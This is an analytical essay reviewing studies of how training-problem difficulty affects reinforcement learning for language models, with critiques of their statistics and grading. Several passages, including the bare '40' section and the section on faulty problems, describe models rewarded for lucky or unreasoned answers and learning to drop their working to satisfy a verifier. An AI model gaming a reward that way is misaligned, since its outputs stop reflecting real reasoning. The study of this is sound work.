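In a blog post about the paper, Ye, one of its three authors, describes the relationship between difficulty and performance as monotonic and advises choosing the hardest problems available, "within reason". On GSM8K, the gains rise from easiest to medium to hardest for all four models. But with only these three levels tested, training on the untested second-hardest tenth might have produced larger gains than training on the hardest.

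### The learnable percentage

Pikus and colleagues explain the gains by how often each subset produced a mixed group, the only kind that GRPO learns from:

learnable percentage = 100 × (steps with a mixed group) / (all steps)

On GSM8K the values were as follows.

| Subset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.7 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 20.9 |
| Medium | 24.5 | 18.9 | 23.3 | 42.0 |
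| Random | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.5 | 39.3 |
| Hardest | 34.1 | 29.5 | 40.2 | 55.2 |

For Qwen3-4B, the easiest problems produced a mixed group on only 37 of 1,000 steps (3.7%), against 341 for the hardest subset, so the model trained on easy problems had hardly been trained at all. Llama started from a lower accuracy, so even its easiest problems produced a mixed group on a fifth of the steps, and its four gains were close together. A weak model can therefore learn much more from its "easy" subset than a strong model can from its own.

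Across models, tasks and subsets, Ye reports an R² of 0.66 between the learnable percentage and the gain in accuracy, so a straight line accounts for about two thirds of the variation in gains. The published values for the three main models give an R² of 0.67. But much of the fit comes from the easy subsets. Across those models' nine GSM8K runs on medium, random or hard problems, R² is 0.28.

The learnable percentage explains well why easy problems did badly, but it doesn't explain how the other subsets ranked nearly as well. For Qwen3-14B, the medium and random subsets had almost equal percentages, 18.9 and 18.4, yet training on the random subset gained over 10 points more. For Phi-4, the random subset had about half as many mixed groups as the hardest subset, yet finished within about a point of it. One possible reason the random subsets did well is their variety. A random tenth of GSM8K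 includes about 75 problems from the hardest tenth along with many easier ones, and a modest number of hard problems may be enough.

Training also partly determines the percentage of mixed groups. A model that quickly masters a subset stops producing mixed groups on it, which lowers the percentage even though training succeeded. A fairer comparison of what models learn from each kind of problem would use dynamic sampling to give every subset the same number of mixed groups. Comparing subsets after equal numbers of steps helps with the more practical question of which problems are the best use of a fixed number of rollouts.

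### Problems the model got wrong once

Pikus and colleagues also tried a selection method that needs less compute. They sorted the problems by whether the starting model got them right or wrong, and trained on each set separately. On GSM8K, training on the wrongly answered problems gave accuracies that were on average 14.3% higher, in relative terms, than training on an equal number of correctly answered ones. The largest advantage was 23.5%. Ye reports that training on the wrongly answered problems also gave a slightly higher average accuracy than training on the full set, 85% against 82%, and concludes that the problems a model already gets right dilute the useful signal.

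This comparison is weaker evidence for training on the *hardest* problems than it looks, because a single failure is a poor measure of a problem's pass rate. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the problems a model failed once would have an average pass rate of one third, and many would be of medium difficulty. The comparison does support dropping problems that the model nearly always solves, but researchers who favour medium difficulty also recommend that.

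### Hard for GSM8K, medium elsewhere

The hardest tenth of GSM8K was within reach of all four models, since it produced mixed groups on 30% to 55% of steps.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested more directly whether a model can solve such problems before reinforcement learning. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and selected 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then gave the model from before reinforcement learning 64 attempts at each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, with an average pass rate of 23.5%. These problems are probably easier than GSM8K's hardest as a whole, because they were selected from those on which training worked. Still, many other studies would class a problem with a 23.5% pass rate as medium.

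Results from harder problems fit this interpretation. When *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* limited training to problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, average scores fell. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tested how far difficulty could be raised during training, using three random seeds. Moving from medium problems to a moderately harder band improved the final model, but moving on to an even harder band consistently made it worse.

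According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba selected only 3,995 problems when it trained the largest Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning. The problems had to be learnable for the model at that stage and as challenging as possible. The hardest tenth of a dataset is learnable only if the dataset is easy enough for the model, as GSM8K was here.

### Suspiciously low starting scores

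Qwen3-14B could gain 39.4 points on GSM8K only if it started at 60.6% or lower. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a score of 92.5% for Qwen3-14B-Base, the same model before any instruction tuning. Similarly, Qwen3-4B must have started at 65.8% or lower, but the published score for its base version is 87.8%. If the trained models finished near the 85% average that Ye gives for the wrongly answered problems, they started at around 50%.

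The two sets of scores come from different prompts and graders, but instruction tuning probably did not make these models 20 or 30 points worse at grade-school arithmetic. Compressing the weights to four bits may have lowered accuracy somewhat. A likelier cause is that the grader missed many correct answers because the models wrote them in an unexpected form. Long answers could also have hit a length limit, since Qwen3 models by default reason at length before they answer. In either case, part of the measured gain would come from learning to finish an answer in the place and format the grader is set up to check.

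In the gains table, Llama gained 36.5 points from training on the tenth of GSM8K that it already solved most often, and Phi-4 gained 29.6 points on object tracking from training on its 12 easiest problems. Both gains could well come from learning a format, since so few easy problems seem unlikely to teach that much reasoning.

The advantage of training on hard problems might even come from format learning. If the grader misses an answer, the attempt counts as a failure and lowers the problem's measured pass rate. The "hardest" subset would then contain many problems whose answers the model tends to format badly. The "easiest" subset would contain problems whose answers it already formats well, so it would have nothing to learn about format from them. A random subset would still contain plenty of problems with badly formatted answers and do nearly as well as the hardest, as it did on GSM8K.

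Other experiments show that format effects can be this large, though they don't show that such effects occurred here. Du and colleagues graded the same answers strictly, requiring the correct answer inside the markers taught in training, and leniently, ignoring the markers. After a short GRPO run, the strict accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and its use of the markers rose from 9% to 53%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Reasoning also improved later, as lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 more training steps.

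Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separated the two effects in four 7B models released by other groups. Lyu graded the models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using both standard graders and a program that also recognizes answers stated in the running text. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, 82% of the gain measured by the standard graders disappeared when the program did the grading. On GSM8K and MATH500, however, the format gain was close to zero for graders that read only the answer box, because the models already put nearly all their answers there before training.

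Reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise GSM8K scores by teaching answer format only if the starting model doesn't already answer in the way the grader expects. The low starting scores in the experiments by Pikus and colleagues suggest that theirs did not answer that way. Lyu's method could settle whether the gains came from format or reasoning without any new training, by regrading the saved answers with a more lenient program and counting those that were cut off by the length limit. If the hardest subset still led by as much, reasoning would be the better explanation.

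### One question on AIME

Pikus and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to much harder problems by giving the GSM8K-trained versions of Qwen3-4B the AIME 2025-I, the first of that year's two AIME exams. The starting model had a pass@8 score of 33.3%, as did the models trained on easy and random problems. The model trained on medium problems scored 26.7%, and the one trained on the hardest problems scored 40.0%. They conclude that only training on the hardest problems meaningfully improves performance on problems unlike those in the training set.

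The AIME has 15 questions, so these scores correspond to five, four and six questions solved. The advantage of hard training is one question, which luck could easily explain, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If three of the 15 questions each had a 50% chance of being solved at pass@8 and the outcome on the rest were certain, the standard deviation of the total would be about 0.9 questions, and models of identical ability would often score anywhere from four to six. The AIME result is compatible with a benefit from hard problems, but it adds almost no evidence for one.

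AIME is also the only test in the study that differs from the training task, and it too tests mathematics. The appendix states that hard examples have no advantage for knowledge tasks, but the experiments include no knowledge, programming or science tasks. If training on the hardest tenth had made the models worse at simple programming, as harder mathematics data appeared to do in the GURU experiment, these tests would not have detected it.

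## Two studies in which hard data helps on a wide range of tests

A team at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE tested much more widely than Pikus and colleagues. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), they trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model on easy, hard or mixed problems and tested each on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, logic, programming and mathematics. The version trained only on hard problems had the highest average score. This is some of the strongest evidence that hard-only training need not damage general reasoning, although the lead was small and no version beat the starting model's average.

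### Hard-only training came first of five

The starting model, NebulaExp-Ins-SFT, was a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that the team had fine-tuned on 150,000 worked answers. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each mathematics and instruction-following problem five times and each programming problem twice. They then compared five ways of choosing training data:

- **Unfiltered:** all problems.
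- **Mixed:** pass rates above 0 and below 1.
- **Easy:** pass rates from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1.
- **Hard:** pass rates above 0 and below 0.5.
- **Curriculum:** the easy problems first, then the hard ones.

Each run made four passes through about 10,000 problems, with groups of five rollouts. The first table covers the general tests. MMLU-Redux covers many academic subjects, GPQA-Diamond is a selection of difficult questions from GPQA, C-Eval consists of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench mixes several kinds of task.

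| General test | Start | Unfiltered | Mixed | Easy | Hard | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 84.07 | 84.60 | 84.40 | 84.50 | 84.37 | 84.43 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52.53 | 52.02 | 53.54 | 49.49 | 52.02 | 51.01 |
| C-Eval | 82.91 | 82.32 | 83.66 | 82.17 | 81.95 | 83.21 |
| LiveBench | 46.50 | 45.60 | 45.30 | 45.30 | 46.60 | 46.50 |
| Average of these four | 66.50 | 66.14 | 66.73 | 65.37 | 66.24 | 66.29 |

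The second table gives the remaining tests. IFEval, like IFBench, tests instruction following, and AutoLogi and ZebraLogic are sets of logic puzzles.

| Other test | Start | Unfiltered | Mixed | Easy | Hard | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.08 | 76.89 | 79.85 | 80.22 | 78.37 | 78.56 |
| MATH500 | 88.60 | 89.40 | 91.00 | 91.80 | 90.20 | 91.60 |
| AIME 2024 | 44.17 | 40.83 | 41.88 | 40.21 | 42.50 | 46.67 |
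| AIME 2025 | 28.75 | 31.87 | 26.84 | 29.33 | 33.75 | 28.33 |
| AutoLogi | 81.08 | 79.04 | 80.49 | 80.04 | 80.88 | 78.82 |
| ZebraLogic | 61.50 | 52.60 | 51.70 | 51.60 | 52.00 | 51.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | 23.65 | 23.65 | 23.95 | 19.16 | 25.45 | 24.25 |
| Average of all 11 | 60.99 | 59.89 | 60.24 | 59.44 | 60.74 | 60.41 |

On the four general tests alone, the mixed data did best and the hard data came third, half a point behind. The hard run's overall lead over the mixed run comes from AIME 2025, where it scored about 7 points higher. Without that test, the mixed run would lead the hard run by 0.1 points, and the curriculum would come first.

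A gap of 7 points on AIME 2025 is about two of its 30 questions. When *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) evaluated the same trained model on this test six times, the score ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%. Repeating the training adds more variation. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks with tools, found that its average scores were reproducible to within about 2 points across training runs. The five averages in the ZTE paper span only 1.3 points, and that paper gives one result for each.

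The ZTE team suggests that hard-only data beat the curriculum because a model this small benefits from concentrated practice on hard problems, but the lead was only 0.33 points, which hardly needs an explanation. Other settings mattered more than the choice between hard and mixed data. With the mixed data, increasing the group size from five to ten rollouts raised the average from 60.24 to 61.11 and the AIME 2025 score from 26.84 to 32.08, though training took 1.7 times as long.

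### What counted as hard

A problem counts as "hard" if the model solves it in one or two of five attempts, and "easy" if it solves it in three or four. A problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving on each attempt is equally likely to be labeled hard or easy, with a 47% chance of each. The two sets therefore probably contain many problems of similar difficulty, which would shrink any difference between the runs.

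With two attempts at each programming problem, the pass rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so by the stated rule the hard set contained no programming problems. Yet the hard run scored highest on LiveCodeBench and the easy run scored lowest. Either the team used a different rule for programming, or the hard run improved without training on programming problems, in which case the two sets differed in subject as well as difficulty.

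### No run beat the starting average

All five averages are below the starting model's 60.99. Only the two logic-puzzle tests fell in every run, AutoLogi by 0.2 to 2.3 points and ZebraLogic by 9 or 10. None of the four general tests did, and MMLU-Redux rose slightly in every run.

The hard run averages less than the starting model only because of ZebraLogic. Without that test, the hard run would average 61.6, the curriculum run 61.3 and the mixed run 61.1, compared with 60.9 for the starting model. ZebraLogic scores fell by almost the same amount whatever the training data, so difficulty can't explain the drop.

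It is also odd that the ZebraLogic score didn't fall in the team's final run, which used 53,000 problems with the mixed filter. That model scored 61.80 on ZebraLogic and 61.85 on average. The small runs may have started from an earlier version of the model, in which case 60.99 is the wrong baseline for them.

The published results table compares the runs with a different baseline, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched off. All five runs score below that model on MMLU-Redux, LiveBench and IFEval. But NebulaExp-Ins-SFT was already behind on all three before reinforcement learning, so these gaps are not evidence that training at any difficulty level did harm.

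### Why the later reasoning model trained on medium problems

The team did not use hard-only training for either of its final models. For the 53,000-problem run, it justified the mixed filter by its small gain over unfiltered data, but did not explain why it hadn't chosen the hard-only filter, which had produced a larger gain.

They also built a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before answering. They sorted problems into easy, medium and hard by the correctness and confidence of its answers, then kept 8,000 medium ones so that the model could still learn from them. Half concerned instruction following, and the rest covered mathematics, science and programming.

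"Medium" here is relative to a much stronger model. Before reinforcement learning, the reasoning model scored 77.92% on AIME 2024, compared with 44.17% for NebulaExp-Ins-SFT. Many problems of medium difficulty for the reasoning model would be hard for NebulaExp-Ins-SFT, so the choices of medium and hard problems conflict less than they appear to.

The reasoning model's average on five tests rose from 73.88 to 75.17 after two passes through the 8,000 problems. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose by 4.55 points, while its MATH500 score fell by 1.6. The team didn't train a version on easy or hard problems for comparison, so the result doesn't show that medium problems are best for this model.

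### Training on one level at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, separated the difficulty levels more cleanly. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one level at a time. They tested every model on an equal number of questions from each level. Scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 questions per level and 200 in total.

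| Training data | 3B, level 1 | 3B, level 5 | 3B, average | 7B, level 1 | 7B, level 5 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 22.5 | 69.0 | 97.5 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| Level 1 | 97.5 | 32.5 | 72.0 | 97.5 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| Level 2 | 95.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 78.0 |
| Level 3 | 97.5 | 45.0 | 77.0 | 97.5 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| Level 4 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 81.0 |
| Level 5 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 78.5 | 97.5 | 52.5 | 81.5 |

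(The averages cover all five test levels. For training on level 2, the paper prints 72 and 79, but its own scores average 72.5 and 78.)

On average, the 7B models trained on levels 4 and 5 scored higher than those trained on levels 1 to 3 at every test level. The same was true of the 3B models, except on level 1 questions, where those trained on levels 4 and 5 scored slightly lower. Hard training did not appear to make models of either size worse at easy mathematics, since no hard-trained model scored below its starting model on level 1.

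The size of the benefit is less certain. The 7B model trained on level 5 correctly answered only five more questions out of 200 than it had before training. The 3B model correctly answered 19 more, but its starting score may be unrepresentative, because before training it solved 22.5% of the level 5 test questions, compared with 43.5% of the level 5 training problems.

Chen and Zhang's team also used accuracy on these same 200 questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. This inflates the gains over the untrained models and would hide any loss of easier skills later in a run that improved at first.

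The paper's other argument for hard data rests on a flawed measure. The paper averages each model's accuracy over every level except the one it trained on, and finds that this average rises with training difficulty. But the average leaves out the hardest questions for a model trained on level 5 and the easiest ones for a model trained on level 1. In the table's source data, even the untrained 7B model averages 74.4% without level 1 and 86.3% without level 5, a rise of 12 points without any training.

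All the tests in this experiment were mathematical, so it did not measure effects on knowledge or programming. Another experiment in the paper suggests that training on a narrow range of topics can hurt performance even within mathematics. The team trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on problems progressively less similar in meaning to the training set. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each test had 80 problems, so that loss is only about two questions. Still, a hard subset that happens to cover few topics could cause losses unrelated to difficulty.

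### Training reward is a poor guide

A model training on hard problems fails often, so its average reward stays low, but it may still be learning useful skills. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven selections of mathematics problems and compared the reward at the end of training with later test accuracy. The correlation was −0.18 across individual runs and +0.03 across the averages of the seven selections.

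Three of the seven selections depended on how strongly each problem activated 46 attention heads, components of the network that seem especially important for reasoning. This score is almost unrelated to difficulty and explains less than 2% of the variation in pass rates. Training on the lowest-scoring tenth of problems ended with an average reward of 0.265, yet gave the best results on GSM8K. Training on the full dataset gave an even lower reward, 0.200, and worse GSM8K results, so a low reward isn't a sign of good training data either. Seven averages are also too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship between reward and test results.

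The study also shows how much scores can vary by chance. For the low-scoring tenth, five runs that differed only in their random seed scored from 64.6% to 75.0% on MATH500. On GSM8K, the tenth's average lead over random selection was 2.0 points, but leaving out one seed cuts it to 1.0. Differences of a point or two between single runs, like those in the ZTE experiment, are therefore weak evidence.

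*Chart-RL* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about charts, found a similar split between training and test results. Easy tasks led to higher accuracy during training but lower scores on both tests. With hard tasks, training accuracy started at about 20% and improved throughout, and both test scores rose.

### How these experiments differ from those that found harm

The most important difference is probably the threshold for calling a problem hard. ZTE's hard set excluded problems that the model failed on every attempt, and the untrained 7B model in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* already solved 52% of the level 5 training problems. Stricter definitions of "hard" have given worse results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems selected by number of failed attempts. Average accuracy on five mathematics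 tests was 42.0% when the cut-off was one failed attempt, 37.7% when it was four and 35.5% when it was eight.

In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), models trained on problems with a pass rate below 5% eventually mastered them, but their test accuracy first rose and then fell sharply, even below its starting level. In a travel-planning experiment, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of 25.9% after training on 1,000 hard problems and 49.9% after training on 1,000 problems of mixed difficulty.

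The training subjects also differed. The GURU comparison that found a loss on HumanEval used only mathematics, whereas ZTE's training data also included instruction following, which may help a model keep its answers correctly formatted. When the ZTE team fine-tuned a model on worked mathematics solutions alone, the model scored only 14.83 on LiveCodeBench, partly because the grader often couldn't extract its badly formatted code. Adding programming data largely solved the problem.

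ZTE's team and Chen and Zhang's team also started from models that had already learned to answer in a regular format, and penalized drift from the starting model. GURU started from a base model and used no such penalty. The penalty may matter less than the starting model, since removing it from ZTE's mixed-data run changed the average by only 0.17 points.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of a model that researchers evaluate, affects how much harm they see. GURU's harder run looked much better at its peak than after its late collapse, and *Rethinking RL Evaluation* reports only the checkpoints that did best on its test. In the experiment with pass rates below 5%, the drop usually came after the model had mastered its training problems, so researchers who stopped training earlier would have missed it.

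Neither study tested simple programming, where GURU's largest loss occurred. The closest comparison is on ZTE's easier tests, where hard-only training scored lower than easy-only training by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 1.9 on IFEval. Those gaps are in the same direction as GURU's loss, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

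## Easy, medium and hard problems compared: why the middle did best

The ZTE team excluded every problem that its model failed on all attempts. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026), another team trained models on such problems separately and found the clearest inverse-U pattern so far. Models trained on problems that the starting model sometimes solved did best, followed by models trained on problems it always solved, and then by models trained on problems it failed in all eight attempts. The first group did much better than the last, but the difference between the first group and models trained on the full dataset is too small to trust.

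### Sorting problems by repeated attempts

The team gave the starting model k attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and sorted the problems by the results:

- **Hard@k:** no attempt was correct.
- **Medium@k:** at least one attempt was correct, but not all.
- **Easy@k:** every attempt was correct.

The main comparisons use k = 8, which is also the number of rollouts per problem during training. Medium@8 is a broad category that covers anything from one success to seven, so "medium" here means roughly "within reach". A problem with a 10% pass rate has a 57% chance of counting as medium, although it would be considered hard in most other studies.

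The sets also differ in size. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to solve a problem, so the hard sets shrink as k grows, while the medium sets grow. Every run had the same budget of rollouts, so models trained on smaller sets saw each problem more often. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smaller of the two main models, solved 65% of MATH500 before training. If the training problems are about as difficult as those in MATH500, hard@1 contains about 2,600 problems, and the budget allows nearly three passes through it, compared with about one through the full dataset. Some of the differences in results between the sets could therefore come from the variety of problems rather than their difficulty.

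### What each set did

The table gives average accuracy on AMC, MATH500, AIME 2024, and two larger sets of demanding problems, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All problems | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy@8 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium@2 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| Medium@4 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 19.7 |
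| Medium@8 | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard@1 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 19.5 |
| Hard@2 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 19.4 |
| Hard@4 | 32.6 | 37.7 | 20.7 |
| Hard@8 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

For both Qwen models, accuracy fell steadily from hard@1 to hard@8. With the 7B model, medium@8 beat hard@8 by 8 points on MATH500, 14 on OlympiadBench and 18 on Minerva Math. These gaps are far larger than sampling noise on tests of several hundred questions. The DeepSeek model learned almost nothing from any of the sets, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of difficulty.

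Medium@8 beat the full dataset by only 0.5 points with the smaller Qwen model and 1.0 with the larger. Each model had one attempt at each AIME question, so a single question moves the five-test average by 0.7 points. Without AIME, the smaller model would have averaged slightly higher when trained on the full dataset. The table in the paper also gives that model's full-data AMC score as 50.76%, which is impossible on a test of 83 questions, while another table gives 40.96%. The team concludes that removing hard problems makes training more efficient. That may be right, but medium@8 also leaves out the easy problems, and its lead over the full dataset is weak evidence either way.

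The paper reports that the two Qwen models scored 5.8 and 11.2 points lower after hard@8 training than after training on all problems. Compared with no training, the smaller model gained 1.0 point and the larger lost 0.7, so on average the hardest problems mostly failed to help. One reason is that they produced few mixed groups. The team also trained the 1.5B model on 190 problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, leaving the drift penalty as the main influence on the weights.

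### Training on a single problem

An average near the starting score could mean that every hard problem is useless, or that some help and others do harm. To find out which, the team trained the 1.5B model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each category.

The method comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem, so the model made 1,024 attempts at it per step. One well-chosen problem raised the same model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as a set of 1,209 problems did.

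The next table summarizes the thirty runs in the difficulty study, using the same five-test average. The model started at 31.1%.

| Category | Lowest run | Mean of ten runs | Highest run | Runs below the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy@8 | 33.4 | 35.1 | 36.2 | 0 |
| Medium@8 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 0 |
| Hard@8 | 26.0 | 32.6 | 39.8 | 2 |

Training on easy and medium problems worked about equally well. Results for hard problems varied much more, and the training rewards help to explain why. Three of the hard problems never produced a reward, and the models trained on them finished close to where they started.

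The best of all thirty runs used a problem labelled "hard", but the model was already solving it 43% of the time when training began. At that pass rate, the model has about a 1% chance of failing eight times in a row, so a few problems in a set of thousands will be labelled hard through bad luck.

On the other six hard problems, the reward rose from at most 0.02 to at least 0.98, and average test scores after training ranged from 26.0% to 35.5%. The worst run lowered the MATH500 score from 64.0% to 48.0%, and another lowered the AMC score from 41.0% to 28.9%. A third scored lower on three of the five tests, although its average rose. Easy problems started with rewards of 0.70 to 0.88, so the model needed only a small adjustment to learn them. Hard problems, which it almost never solved at first, require it to change its behaviour much more, and this creates more opportunity to damage other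 skills.

These losses may be compatible with the earlier one-problem experiments, even though those experiments reported gains. Wang and Yang's team also tried two problems that almost never earned a reward, one because its stored answer was wrong and one because it was too difficult. Training on them raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 54.0% and 45.0%, respectively. But the difficulty study measured the same untrained model at 64% to 65% on the same test, presumably with a different prompt. Against that baseline, both results would be heavy losses. Wang and Yang's team attribute a large part of their gains to the model learning the expected answer format, and such gains could hide damage to reasoning.

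Results from training on a single problem may not carry over to other subjects or training methods. In programming, *DRIVE* (2025) reports that training on one problem barely affected performance on most others, though learning a hard problem could help with other hard ones. In distillation, where a teacher model guides the learner even when every answer is wrong, *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that training on a single problem often worked better when the problem was harder.

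All five tests in the difficulty study are mathematical, so the harmful runs show that training on a hard problem can damage a model's existing mathematical ability, but not that it damages reasoning in general. Wang and Yang's team tested several of their models on ARC, a set of science questions for schoolchildren. Accuracy on the easier part rose from 48.0% to 52.0% after training on one problem and to 55.8% after training on another, but fell to 42.2% after training on all 1,209. The model was already likely to solve both single problems, so we can't infer from these gains what a hard problem would do outside mathematics.

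### How rewarding a bare "40" damaged the model

The most instructive of the harmful examples is the geometry problem for which the verifier accepted a bare "40" with no argument.

GRPO then made bare answers more likely. Rare successes receive large advantages, and the team's version of GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so at the same advantage, a token in a correct 10-token answer gets fifty times the weight of a token in a correct 500-token solution. Once the model could reliably write the number alone, nearly every rollout received the full reward, and the reward gave the model no incentive to write out its reasoning again.

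Average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH500, 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC, and 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench. The model had learned to leave out intermediate steps on problems where it needed them. Because length fell first, the team suggests monitoring it as an early warning.

One-problem training exaggerates the danger from any single lucky answer. If a model picked a whole number between −100 and 100 at random, it would hit 40 about 0.5% of the time, or about five times per step with 1,024 attempts. In an ordinary run, the problem gets only eight rollouts per pass, so the chance of at least one hit in a pass is 4%. But a large set of hard problems creates many chances for lucky answers.

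### Why hard problems reward more bad reasoning

A simple formula from Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, shows why luck matters most on hard problems. Let r be the chance that the model reaches the right answer by reasoning, and g the chance that it gets there some other way when reasoning fails. Then

pass rate = r + (1 − r) × g

Suppose g is 0.5%. If r is 50%, only about one in 200 correct answers is lucky, but if r is 0.1%, about 83% are lucky. Wang and Basu's team also classified the answers in the MATH training set and found that 56% have a form a model could plausibly guess, such as a small whole number or a simple fraction. These answers are more common among the easiest problems (69%) than the hardest (46%), but that difference is minor compared with the effect of r.

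Measurements on real rollouts support this. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind correct answers from three other models. It found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of those answers, most often on problems with low pass rates. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% even as accuracy rose. Penalizing these answers improved the final AIME score but slowed progress at first. Ding and colleagues conclude that correct answers with flawed reasoning are useful early in training, when the model can't yet produce sound solutions, and hold it back later.

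A model that gives an answer without working is not necessarily guessing. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a 4B model answer competition problems with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test, and for 83% of problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right answer without a derivation. They think memorization during pretraining is a likely contributor. Even if the model remembered the answer, rewarding it would still teach the model that it can leave out the argument.

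### Problems that are hard because they are faulty

The difficulty study gives six more examples of harmful hard problems. They are simple word problems, and some are hard only because of the stored answer or the grader:

- **Wrong stored answer:** The question asks what a man spent on pills over 14 days. The stored answer, 41, is the cost for one day. The model correctly answered 574 and got no reward.
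- **Number format:** The model answered 18.00 where the stored answer was 18.
- **Misread goal:** A girl misses her daily target for sit-ups on two days and wants to make up the shortfall on the third. The model treated the daily target as a total for all the days.
- **Missing last step:** Asked how many weasels and rabbits were left altogether, the model gave 64 and 32 without adding them.
- **Invented calculation:** The model wrote a correct program for a subtraction, then wrote down 14 as its output. The program would have printed 526.
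- **Mishandled conditions:** The model combined several statements about exam marks incorrectly.

On the pills problem, GRPO would reward only rollouts that misread the question. Wang and Yang's team tested the effect of wrong stored answers. The stored answer to their best-known training problem is 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. Training on the problem brought MATH500 to 74.8% with 12.8 and to 73.4% with 12.7. When they replaced the stored answer with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the model learned to produce it and scored 57.0%. When they used 929725, which the model had no realistic chance of writing, it scored 64.4%. In these single runs, the model did worse when rewarded for answering 4 than when it got no reward.

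A filter that selects difficult problems by keeping those a model failed eight times will also keep faulty ones. The GURU team dropped problems that even a strong model never solved, and this rule would remove many of the faulty ones. Without a similar check, some of the harm from hard@8 may come from poor data.

### What changed inside the model

The team also looked for differences in the models' internal activity. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that converts this list into a few active "features" from a large dictionary. One half of the network computes which features are active and how strongly, and the other half uses them to rebuild the original list. The network is trained to rebuild the list accurately with as few active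 features as possible. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the words that activate it.

The team used a version that favours features which stay steady across neighbouring tokens. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on one layer of the 1.5B model after it had learned from all the problems. They then froze the dictionary and applied it to models trained on each difficulty. To find features related to reasoning, they scored each one as follows:

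score = (share of activation on reasoning words) × (evenness across groups of such words)^α − (share of activation on other words)

The list of reasoning words was fixed in advance, and α sets how much evenness matters.

**Easy problems** strengthened features linked to quick calculation and short answers, such as those for the equals sign in "4 · 2 = 8" or the opening of "There are 9 such numbers".

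**Medium problems** strengthened features for the steps of a solution, including words such as "multiplying", "substituting" and "simplifying".

Hard problems weakened more reasoning features than easy or medium problems did, and they strengthened features that respond to filler words such as "so", "it", "they" and "is". There were 35 features that rose only with hard problems, compared with 5 that rose only with easy problems and 4 only with medium ones. A few of the 35 favour words used in proofs, such as "implies" and "assume", but many of the rest are probably statistical artefacts.

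The team takes this as evidence that medium problems teach reusable methods, while hard ones often teach the model to sound as if it is reasoning. That fits the test scores, but the team labels similar words differently. It counts words that introduce a conclusion as signs of reasoning when medium problems strengthen them, but treats "therefore" as filler when hard problems strengthen it. The count of 35 is also less striking than it looks. The team counted a feature only if it rose with one set and not with the other two, so both the easy and medium counts exclude features that both sets strengthened.

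### What feature labels can show

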